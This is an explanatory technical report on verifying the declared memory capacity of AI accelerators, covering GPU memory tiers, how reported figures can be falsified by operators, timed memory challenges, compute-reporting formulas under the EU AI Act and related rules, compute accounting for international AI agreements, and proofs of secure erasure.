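# Verifying the Declared Memory Capacity of AI Accelerators

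## Accelerator memory and what an operator declares about it

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), with fast memory mounted beside it. That memory has to hold a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, along with the working data for every request in progress. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 GB for the weights alone, so an operator with 80 GB chips has to split it over two. Buyers, renters and regulators therefore care about memory capacity, and they mostly get the figure from the operator.

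Suppose an operator declares that each of its chips has 80 GB of memory. A verifier, an outside party who does not trust the operator's hardware or software, wants to check this over a network link. (Many papers call the operator the "prover".) The verifier can do little more than send messages and time the replies. It can ask the machine how much memory it has, but the operator controls the reply. It can also set a task that only a machine with 80 GB could finish before a deadline. Whether such a task can work depends first on what other memory the operator could use in place of the chip's own.

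### The kinds of memory in a server

Memory gets slower as it gets bigger. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation, is a good example because outsiders have measured most of its memory levels. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes two pieces of silicon that appear to software as a single device, with 148 cores and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) totalling 192 GB. HBM is DRAM, the same basic technology as a laptop's main memory, stacked in layers inside the processor's package.

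Each core has registers for the numbers it is using, a small first-level (L1) cache, and a separate store for matrix arithmetic. All the cores share a larger second-level (L2) cache. *Nvidia's B200*, from the hardware-testing site Chips and Cheese, reports timings of single accesses to both caches. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) tested the larger memories in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, using a GB200, which joins B200 GPUs to NVIDIA's own CPU. They ran the same streaming calculation on data in HBM and then on data in host memory, the DRAM attached to the CPU.

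| Memory | Capacity per GPU | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB per core, about 37 MB in all | inside the core | Chips and Cheese |
| Matrix store | 256 KB per core, about 37 MB in all | inside the core | Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran |
| L1 cache and shared memory | 256 KB per core, about 37 MB in all | 19.6 ns per access | Chips and Cheese |
| L2 cache | 126 MB | about 150 ns to the nearer half; 21 TB/s | Chips and Cheese |
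| HBM | 192 GB | 3,963 GB/s | Graddon and colleagues |
| Host memory | varies with the server | 304 GB/s | Graddon and colleagues |

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) reports that a single HBM access takes 656 clock cycles on the H800, an 80 GB card of the older Hopper generation. This is about 374 ns at the card's top clock rate. Chips and Cheese found HBM access somewhat slower on the B200 than on the H100, the comparable Hopper card. Disks, the tier below host memory, hold terabytes but read at about 10 GB/s per drive, with delays of many microseconds.

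The B200's on-chip memory totals roughly 240 MB, a little over a thousandth of its HBM, so an operator who is 40 GB short cannot make up the difference from caches. Servers have plenty of host memory that could be used instead, but on the GB200 it is thirteen times slower than HBM. The gap is wider on most servers, which connect the processor and GPU over PCIe rather than a special fast link like the GB200's. Fifth-generation PCIe carries about 64 GB/s each way.

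### Capacity, and what the figure counts

Capacity is how much data the memory holds, and bandwidth is how fast data moves in and out. Inferring one from the other is unsafe, even though the two tend to rise together from one generation to the next. The H800 card that Luo and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists a chip with the same 80 GB and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s.

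Arithmetic speed is an even worse guide to memory capacity. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 performs exactly as many operations per second as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, 76 percent more. A matrix multiplication benchmark could not reliably distinguish the two chips if its data fit in either one. The model name is not enough to establish capacity either, because NVIDIA sold the H100 first with 80 GB and then with 96 GB, as The Next Platform reported. Establishing the capacity therefore requires counting the memory or filling it.

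Even an honest operator has some choice about which number to declare, partly because "gigabyte" has two meanings. It can mean a billion bytes or 1,024 mebibytes (MiB), which is about 7 percent more. The blog post *Why does an NVIDIA H100 80GB card offer 85.52 GB?* lists the reported memory of several cards, including 81,559 MiB for an "80 GB" H100, which is 85.5 GB in decimal units and 79.65 in binary ones. For the GB200, Graddon and colleagues found 189,471 MiB visible to software on each GPU, which is 198.7 decimal gigabytes or 185 binary ones. The nominal 192 falls between the two and matches neither.

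Error correction can also reduce the capacity a card reports. Server memory stores extra check bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *GPU Memory Less Than Promised*, HBM has dedicated storage for these bits, while cards with the cheaper GDDR memory keep them in ordinary memory and lose capacity to them. In the blog post's table, the L40S, a GDDR card sold as 48 GB, reports 46,068 MiB, which is close to fifteen sixteenths of 48 binary gigabytes (46,080 MiB). Turning error correction off would restore the missing sixteenth without changing the hardware.

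The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, also reserves some of the memory. Red Hat's *What is the significance of "FB memory usage" and "BAR1 memory usage"* shows sample output for a card with 23,034 MiB in total, of which 556 MiB, or 2.4 percent, is reserved. Capacity can also drop temporarily on a healthy machine. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's query tool, describes a memory fault after which the GPU runs with part of its memory offline until someone resets the GPU.

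So a declaration should state its unit and whether the figure is physical or usable memory, and a verifier has to allow a margin of a few percent. That margin matters little when the verifier suspects that a chip declared as 80 GB has only 40 GB, but it matters much more when the verifier is trying to detect a missing 2 GB.

### Where the reported number comes from

Software normally looks up a GPU's memory capacity rather than measuring it. When a user runs nvidia-smi, it calls a library, which calls the driver. The library's documentation, NVIDIA's *nvmlMemory_v2_t*, defines fields for total physical memory, memory reserved for the driver or firmware, free memory and used memory. The driver may get its figure from firmware, the low-level program that runs on the GPU. In *gpu*, a patch for a new Linux driver (Fernandes, 2026), for example, the driver requests a table of memory regions from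 the firmware, excludes those that are reserved or protected, adds up the sizes of the rest and prints the total.

A remote verifier sees only the text at the end of this chain, and the operator can change it at any link. Firmware is the hardest link to tamper with because NVIDIA signs it, but anyone with administrator rights can replace the driver, the library or the query tool, or edit the reply before sending it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress the device's usage counters.

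Faking a reported memory figure takes little skill. NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* documents a tool that makes a cluster advertise GPUs it does not have, with a product name and memory size the user can set. The tool is meant for developers who want to test scheduling software without buying hardware, but it shows that a reported memory figure need not correspond to a physical chip. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware itself, is harder to forge, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and its keys.

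### Too much and too little

An operator can lie by overstating or understating an accelerator's memory, and different operators have reason to do each. A company that rents out GPUs gains by overstating if customers pay more for a large-memory version. It can supply the small-memory version and call it the large one, and customers whose models fit in the smaller memory might never notice. The price difference can be large. When the H200 was new, The Next Platform estimated that NVIDIA would almost have to charge one and a half to two times as much for it as for the H100, given how much faster the extra memory made it.

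A party to an agreement that limits computing benefits from understating its accelerators' memory. The undeclared memory can hold an undeclared model or support more simultaneous work on a declared one. If inspectors estimate what a data centre could have done from its listed hardware, listing 141 GB chips as 80 GB chips makes the estimate too low. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for this kind of operator, a government that is colluding with all of its domestic companies and trying to run forbidden workloads secretly.

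A memory challenge can expose an operator who overstates an accelerator's capacity, because answering it would require memory that does not exist. But a challenge alone does not expose hidden memory, since an operator who understates capacity can answer every question using only the declared part.

### A timed challenge in its simplest form

The verifier first sends a large block of data called the fill, or has the operator generate it, and the operator must write it across the memory under test. The fill has to be incompressible so that the operator can't store it in less memory. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran prepared data for tests of the B200's decompression hardware, random data did not shrink at all, but a repetitive pattern shrank 15-fold and a buffer of zeros shrank 245-fold, enough to fit 80 GB of zeros in a third of a gigabyte.

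At a moment the operator cannot predict, the verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and asks for a value that depends on both the nonce and the fill. Monfared and colleagues give a detailed design for GPUs. Their verifier waits for a random interval (up to 120 seconds in their tests) and then sends a batch of nonces. The GPU combines these with the fill in a hash function, which condenses its input into a short digest. This hash function reads scattered memory locations in an order that depends on intermediate results. The operator returns a single digest. Because the nonces are new each time, the operator cannot compute the answers in advance and discard the fill.

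Finally, the verifier checks that the answer is correct and that it arrived before a deadline. A correct answer alone would show only that the data exists somewhere, perhaps in host memory or on a disk. A question about a single location would be useless because one HBM access takes under half a microsecond, and a millisecond of random variation in the network is longer than two thousand such accesses. The question has to touch enough data for the small delays to add up to more than that variation.

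On a GB200, reading all 198.7 GB from HBM at 3,963 GB/s takes 50 milliseconds. If 40 GB of the fill were really in host memory, reading that part alone would take 132 milliseconds at 304 GB/s. The difference should still be detectable over an ordinary network connection. But the operator can read from both places at once. Host memory could deliver 15 GB in the same 50 milliseconds, so a shortfall of up to 7.7 percent would not delay a straight read-through of the data. For an H100, which reads host memory over PCIe, the same calculation gives about 2 percent. These figures assume idealised rates. A question that forces one access to wait for the result of another would reduce the shortfall an operator could hide, since the operator could not fetch the slow parts ahead of time.

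Graddon and colleagues measured the effect of running out of memory in a study of ordinary performance. A GB200 streamed data at about 4,700 GB/s when the data took up 90 percent or less of the visible memory. The speed fell to 2,385 GB/s at 105 percent and 968 GB/s at 125 percent. NVIDIA's standard software was moving the overflow to and from host memory. An operator determined to hide a shortage would write something more efficient, so the drop in a real test could be smaller. The experiments also show how a false alarm could occur. Data that the main processor had written and the GPU had not yet touched moved at only 14 GB/s on first use, even though the machine had memory to spare. A verifier therefore has to make sure that the fill has reached the HBM before starting the timing.

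Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators. Their test assumes that the size of the memory is known, and they built it to catch an operator using that memory for something else. Using the test as evidence about capacity requires a further argument, from cryptography, that the operator could not have compressed the data used to fill the memory or recomputed it on demand.

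### Rented machines and inspected machines

In the cloud case, the verifier is a tenant who rents a machine, suspects it has less memory than advertised, and runs the test on it. The tenant can choose the software and, having paid for the machine, can fill its whole memory without disturbing anyone. But the provider controls the layer underneath. Tenants often work inside a virtual machine, where the provider's software determines what hardware they appear to have and can also adjust the clock they read. A careful tenant therefore times the replies on a computer elsewhere.

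Virtual machines also complicate checks of honest declarations. A provider may divide one card among several customers, each of whom sees only a slice of its memory. Release notes for NVIDIA's virtual GPU software list a known fault in which a 4,096 MB slice shows up as 3,963 MB. A customer can test the declared size of the slice but not the full size of the card.

In the on-premise case, an inspector tests a machine in its owner's building. The inspector can be close to the hardware, which removes most of the network delay, and may be able to bring equipment. Monfared and colleagues distinguish situations by which parts the verifier can trust. In the hardest, both the host computer and the GPU are under hostile control. They also consider a trusted host with an untrusted GPU. An inspector who supplied the host computer would be in roughly that position, and the owner would have far fewer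 places to interfere.

Physical access could also involve the measures in Cankaya's proposal, in which guards or cameras record who enters the data centre and which devices they handle, while inspectors check samples of the equipment and its wiring. Cankaya treats any chip that the relying party did not make as untrusted, even after inspection, because looking at a processor does not reveal what its circuits do. The owner, in turn, has to assume that the inspector would like to steal model weights, and so will resist foreign software on its machines. A full-memory test also leaves no room for a model while the fill occupies the HBM, so the owner has to stop work on every chip under test and reload everything afterwards.

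## How declared hardware figures are used in compute reports and agreements

Filling every chip's memory means stopping work across a data centre, so a verifier needs a good reason to request it. Existing laws provide little reason because they rarely require operators to report memory. Regulators mostly want to know how much arithmetic went into training a model, which an operator can calculate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

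### The European formula

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sorts them by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

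A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, still gives it as the current figure. (The law firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025.)

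An annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute. A provider can work from the model's design or from the hardware. For the hardware method the European Commission (2025) gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is their peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it used several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. The Commission wants the estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's best judgement, and expects the provider to document its assumptions.

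In the annex's worked examples, memory sizes appear only as part of the chips' names and do not affect the results. One image model took 200,000 GPU-hours on 40 GB A100s, NVIDIA's generation before the H100. At 300 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) and 50 percent utilisation, this comes to about 10²³ FLOP. A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on 80 GB H100s, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 989 TFLOP/s and the same utilisation.

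The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the guidelines as a guide to enforcement that is not legally binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider whose true compute total is a little over 10²⁵ therefore has a reason to understate it. Erben and colleagues worry about two kinds of non-compliance, under-reporting compute and leaving out a training run altogether.

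The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that a notification should give more detail about the cluster, such as the number of chips, the hardware specification and perhaps the network. The hardware specification might well include memory capacity, but they do not list it separately.

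### American rules and a United Nations brief

US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, told companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. The proposal kept the same threshold and covered machines connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. Neither the order nor the proposed rule used memory capacity to decide which clusters to include.

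State laws on frontier AI have followed the European approach of counting training operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. A developer can calculate whether it has exceeded that threshold without knowing how much memory its chips have.

American export controls classify AI chips mainly by processing performance. Since December 2024, they have also classified separately sold HBM by its bandwidth per unit of area. A figure prepared for export purposes would therefore not establish memory capacity. Different versions of the H100, for example, have the same 80 GB of memory but quite different bandwidths.

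One policy document that mentions memory is the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. It argues that outsiders can measure computing resources by examining operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. However, its list of things to verify omits memory under computing capacity, naming only the number of chips, their energy consumption and their computational capabilities. The board also cautions that self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight.

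### A false declaration that a memory test would miss

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. If the chips are H100s, the European formula gives

1,000 × 2,592,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the operator declares them as A100s, with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, the total falls to 3.2 × 10²³. The report then omits more than two thirds of the computation, even though the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation are all correct.

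Both totals are between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so at this scale the lie would not change the model's classification in Europe. With 20,000 chips it would, because the true total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ and the declared one 6.5 × 10²⁴, which stays below the systemic-risk threshold even after adding 30 percent for error. The American cluster threshold had the same weakness. Together, 200,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, twice the reporting limit, but if they were declared as A100s, the total would be only 6.2 × 10¹⁹.

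A memory challenge would not expose this lie, because NVIDIA sold both chips with 80 GB, so the H100s could store the fill and answer on time. A test of arithmetic speed would not expose it either, because the operator can always delay a fast chip's answers. The verifier would need evidence of the chip's model, such as a hardware signature, a registry of chips or a physical inspection.

The regulator could also compare the hardware estimate with one based on the model. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The six comes from the operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

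The two methods give different estimates even when the provider reports honestly. Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, and they cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. They suggest treating a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Declaring H100s as A100s produces a factor of 3.2, which would look unusual but is well below that threshold. The provider also supplies the parameter and token counts, so it can lower them to make the two estimates match.

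Erben and colleagues accept that such comparisons cannot detect fraudulent reporting. For direct verification, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. Billing records from cloud companies would be more independent than the provider's own figures, but some providers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

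Memory capacity can also differ while the compute total stays the same, as with the H100 and the H200. The table compares four false declarations, assuming that the number of chips, running time and utilisation are correct.

| Declared chip | Actual chip | Reported compute | Enough accelerator memory for the declared capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | H100, 80 GB | 3.2 times too low | Yes |
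| H100, 80 GB | H200, 141 GB | Correct | Yes |
| H200, 141 GB | H100, 80 GB | Correct | No |
| H100, 80 GB | A100, 40 GB | 3.2 times too high | No |

A memory test helps here by narrowing down the chip's model. Accelerators come in only a few memory sizes, so a chip that can hold only 40 GB cannot be an H100, and one that can hold 141 GB is not an H100 or any version of the A100. This would help a customer who suspects a supplier of substituting a cheaper chip, but not a regulator dealing with the understatements in the first two rows.

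### Memory as a floor on chip numbers

Memory capacity also sets a minimum number of chips for a declared job. Training takes more memory per parameter than running a finished model. In a common arrangement, each parameter needs 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the correction computed in the backward pass), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this comes to 1,120 GB, enough to fill 14 chips of 80 GB. The intermediate results for the text being processed need additional memory.

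If an operator reports training such a model on eight 80 GB chips, the declared memory is below the floor. This is a reason to ask how the training worked, but it does not prove that the declaration is false. The operator might have kept part of the state in host memory, stored the running averages at lower precision, or trained only a small share of the weights.

The memory floor is also far below the number of chips needed to train a large model from scratch in a practical amount of time. By the approximation above, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fourteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need 36 years to do this, and finishing in 90 days would require about 2,050.

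Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with less data, and the same 14 chips would take about 21 hours to process a billion tokens. Memory is the tighter limit on a job like this, so a verifier concerned about small clusters would find a reliable capacity figure more useful here.

The floor depends on the declared capacity being right. If the 14 chips were really H200s declared as H100s, eight of them, with 1,128 GB in total, could barely hold the training state. The operator could then use the other six for undeclared work. The declared job would take 1.75 times as long as on all 14, but a verifier would notice this only by comparing the work with the time it took.

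### Balancing declared work against the hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates how much computing an operator did and checks that the operator's declared work explains nearly all of it. If it does, the machines the verifier checked ran no large undeclared workload. The method does not cover data centres that the verifier does not know about.

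It is hard to tell from outside how much computing a chip has done, because utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the task, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to address this using sensors outside the chip, such as power meters, and none of the three uses memory capacity as an input.

The simplest approach is to count the hours for which chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

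Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

In the earlier example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days make 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares that the chips are A100s and that it used them for a training run of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that run would account for all 720,000 chip-hours. But if the chips are actually H100s, the same run takes only 227,000 chip-hours at the same utilisation. The operator has 493,000 chip-hours left over, enough for 7.0 × 10²³ undeclared FLOP, more than twice the amount it declared.

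Because the manufacturer might be colluding with the operator, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier estimate the chips' peak speed independently rather than rely on the manufacturer's figure. The verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or take samples apart layer by layer and scan them.

Utilisation is harder to settle. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest operator achieves only 40, the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of the chip-hours, and the rest look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the operator secretly achieves 50, a fifth of the chip-hours are free for other work. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume efficient utilisation and help honest operators reach it. They report that training runs commonly achieve around 50 percent already.

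A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from power consumption. The verifier multiplies the power by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, then adds up the results over time. That efficiency depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling, so the same power reading may be consistent with workloads with different numbers of operations.

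Power readings also include duplicated operations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and the chip can either keep them in memory or discard and recompute them. Baker and colleagues use "model FLOP" for the unique operations and "hardware FLOP" for a count that includes the repeats. The European Commission lets providers leave out recomputation done to save memory.

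An operator could understate its chips' memory to hide other computation. Training normally takes six operations per parameter for each token, or eight if the whole forward pass is repeated. The operator could claim that its chips had no room for the intermediate results, so it had to repeat the whole pass. If it had in fact stored them, a quarter of the operations that the verifier attributes to training could have been used for something else. The memory figure alone would not be enough to establish whether the operator repeated the pass, because recomputing a result can be faster than fetching it from memory even when there is room to keep it, as Baker and colleagues point out.

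The strictest response is to assume no recomputation and require the operator to work without it. This has little effect when a model is only answering requests, because there is normally nothing to recompute, but Baker and colleagues expect it to make training substantially less efficient.

An operator might also pad its declared programs with useless instructions, or declare duplicated model operations as new work. Power readings would not reveal either trick, since the chips would be busy if the operator ran the padding, and the declared total would look right if it did not. Baker and colleagues rely on separate checks of the declared work for this. Trusted chips would re-run random pieces of it and compare the results, including intermediate ones. Compilers and AI models would search the code for computations that don't affect the output, though they consider this kind of code checking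 especially difficult.

The remaining approach is to compare the chips' physical behaviour, such as their pattern of power use or data traffic over time, with what the declared task should produce. This might catch an operator who finds a more efficient method and uses the time saved for something else, but it could fail if the operator compresses the task into fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or tested under attack, and they recommend external sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

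### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya expects that totals such as a model's training compute, or the split between training and running models, would not be enough to catch a government cheating on an AI agreement. In the paper's examples, rival governments might require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, register each version during training, run only approved models, or prevent uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

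Counting operations is almost no help in checking compliance with these rules. Suppose 1,000 chips run an approved model for a day to translate documents, and the next day run it to write fraudulent messages. The chip-hours, operations and power consumption could be the same on both days. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest kind of violation to detect.

The proposed remedy is to record evidence that identifies every forward pass, then re-run random samples to check that the records are true. This would let inspectors check almost any rule, including ones the parties agree on later. But the operator would have to store detailed records of confidential work, and the system would have to screen millions of workloads a day. Cankaya asks readers whether the proposal is too ambitious.

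Rules based on total compute, such as the AI Act's thresholds or a possible treaty limit on the size of training runs, do not need this much detail. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Rough numbers are good enough for that. Mistaking a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one of 4 × 10²⁵ does not matter much when the relevant differences are tenfold.

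Developers can also estimate total compute before training begins. The hardware figures give away less than a model's design or the size of its dataset, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

Totals are also needed alongside detailed records. Even a perfect record of declared workloads is little use if the operator can run undeclared ones, and compute accounting limits how much undeclared work is possible. Cankaya includes resource accounting in the proposed system as a defence against evasion. The case against totals is strong when they are the only evidence, but much weaker when they are used to check whether the other evidence is complete.

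The usefulness of that check depends on its margin of error. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, 5 percent of the computing over 90 days comes to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the European systemic-risk threshold. Baker and colleagues note that developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of capability, so an unexplained 5 percent will matter more in future.

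Evidence about memory could narrow that margin by showing whether an accelerator has room for a second, undeclared model. Cankaya lists wiping memory as a defence against hidden work, but a verifier can confirm that a wipe is complete only if they already know how much memory there is.

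## Cryptographic theory: proving that data fills a memory

In cryptography, a proof of secure erasure is a memory wipe that an outsider can check. The verifier makes a device store so much new data that there is no room left for the old. Even if the verifier does not know the size of the memory, a device that passes must have at least enough to hold the new data, which is all that a check for overstated capacity needs to establish.

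The test works only if the operator stores the data rather than compressing it or regenerating it on demand. A verifier can try to ensure this by sending random data, having the chip generate data that is slow to regenerate, or asking questions that require all the data at once.

### Sending random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed the first such protocol, to clear malware from wireless sensors. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of the memory. The device overwrites its entire memory with them, then reads them out and sends them back, and the verifier compares the two copies.

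A counting argument shows why a device with too little memory fails. Suppose it can store only n − b bits. Its memory has at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ possible states, and each state leads to one reply. There are 2ⁿ equally likely fills, so the reply can be right for at most one fill in 2ᵇ. A device that is 16 bytes short (b = 128) passes with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This holds however fast the operator's processors are and however cleverly the data is encoded.

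The main drawback is the amount of data that must be sent. Filling 80 GB means sending 640 gigabits, which takes 1.6 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link. That speed is normal between GPUs in a training cluster, but few outside verifiers have such a link into the data centre. At 1 Gb/s, the transfer takes almost 11 minutes. If 1,000 chips share a single 400 Gb/s connection, filling them all takes about 27 minutes, and reading everything back takes just as long.

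Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply by having the device return a message authentication code (MAC), a digest that depends on a key as well as on the data. The key is the last part of the random data, at least 128 bits long, so the device cannot start calculating the MAC until it has received everything else. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could update it as each piece of data arrived and then discard the piece.

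*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) points out that the security argument for this version is informal and does not specify what properties the MAC needs. A MAC that hashes the data before mixing in the key could be secure for authenticating messages and still let a device cheat. The device could hash the data on arrival, keep only the hash and wait for the key. Perito and Tsudik's fastest implementation used HMAC, which mixes in the key at the start and so rules out this particular shortcut.

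They also found a way to make the fill useful: the verifier can encrypt the software that the device will need next and send that as the fill, which looks random to anyone without the key. After the device passes, the verifier reveals the key and the device decrypts the software in place. An accelerator could receive model weights this way and avoid a second transfer. However, the verifier would need a copy of the weights, which most operators would share only if the model were already public.

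The original argument assumes that an attacker can change the device's software but not its hardware, that a small read-only memory holds the test routines, and that nobody helps the device during the test. The first assumption fails for an AI accelerator because the operator controls the hardware, and the third may fail because nearby host memory could hold the fill for it. For sensors, Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio to cut off any accomplice. A verifier can't cut off the host in the same way, because the accelerator needs it to communicate at all, so the verifier has to rely on deadlines.

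### How many challenges to send

Timing works better with small questions than with a full read-back. After the fill, the verifier can pick blocks at random and ask for each one. Suppose a fraction δ of the fill is missing. A random challenge falls on stored data with probability 1 − δ. If the verifier chooses each block independently, k challenges all fall on stored data with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ, so the chance of catching the operator is

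P = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

To reach a chosen probability P, the verifier needs k challenges, where k ≥ ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − δ). If an accelerator declares 80 GB but has 64 GB, δ is 0.2 and 21 challenges are enough for 99 percent. If it has 79 GB, δ is 0.0125 and the verifier needs 367.

| Actual memory behind a declared 80 GB | Fraction missing | Challenges for 99% | Challenges for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
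| 40 GB | 50% | 7 | 10 |
| 64 GB | 20% | 21 | 31 |
| 79 GB | 1.25% | 367 | 550 |
| 79.9 GB | 0.125% | 3,682 | 5,523 |

The number of challenges needed, k, depends on the fraction of memory that is missing, δ, and not on the chip's total memory. A chip with ten times the memory therefore needs the same number of challenges to detect the same missing fraction. When δ is small, detecting the shortfall with 99 percent probability takes about 4.6 ÷ δ challenges, so halving δ doubles k.

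Perito and Tsudik use the same formula, which they credit to earlier work on checking files in remote storage. In their example, a sensor's memory has 5,120 blocks, malware occupies 51 of them, and the verifier checks 512. They give the detection probability as 99.94 percent, but the formula gives about 99.4 percent, so the chance of missing the malware is about ten times what their figure implies.

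The fraction is relative to the fill, which has to leave room for the driver's reserved memory. If the verifier therefore fills only 78 GB, an operator whose chip has 79 GB instead of the declared 80 GB can shrink the reserve and store the whole fill, and no number of challenges will reveal the missing gigabyte.

The formula treats each block as either present or absent, but an operator could store part of every block, or some combination of blocks, and guess the rest. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can help when the fill is random. The operator in effect gains at most about one bit per block, which is 0.4 percent of the memory with 256-bit blocks. For a chip that is 1 GB short of 80 GB, the verifier would then need 534 challenges instead of 367 to guarantee a 99 percent chance of detecting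 the shortfall. Larger blocks make the correction negligible.

A more serious assumption is that every challenge about a missing block gets a wrong or late answer. If the operator has thrown the block away, the answer will be wrong. But if the block is in host memory, the answer will be right, and the delay will be too small for a remote verifier to notice. Bursuc and colleagues' model allows an accomplice to rewrite the device's memory between challenges, but not to help between a challenge and its answer. They enforce this by timing each round, assuming that the accomplice is farther away than the device. But an accelerator's most likely accomplice is a few centimetres away, on the same circuit board.

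### Growing the fill from a seed

To avoid sending 80 GB, the verifier can send a short random seed and have the chip expand it into blocks that fill the memory. The blocks need to be quick to produce together, but any one of them must be slow to recompute on its own. Hashing the seed together with each block's number, so that block 7 is the hash of the seed and 7, doesn't meet the second requirement. The result looks random, but an operator could keep only the seed and compute any block with a single hash when the verifier asked for it.

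One solution makes the blocks depend on each other. Take a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node gets a label, which is the hash of the node's number and its parents' labels:

l(v) = h(v, l(v₁), …, l(v_d)), where v₁ to v_d are the parents of v.

The seed determines the hash function h, so the labels differ in every test. The chip calculates the labels in order and keeps a chosen set of them as the fill. If the verifier asks for one of these labels and the chip lacks it, the chip has to recompute it, along with any missing parents, any missing parents of those, and so on.

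Researchers analyse this with a game called pebbling. A pebble on a node means that the operator has that node's label in memory. A player can put a pebble on a node only when all of its parents have pebbles, but can remove a pebble at any time. The number of pebbles on the graph corresponds to the memory used, and the number of placements corresponds to the number of hashes computed. If researchers prove that nobody can pebble a certain graph with fewer than 1,000 pebbles, they can then prove, with some extra work, that nobody can compute the labels without enough memory to hold 1,000 of them.

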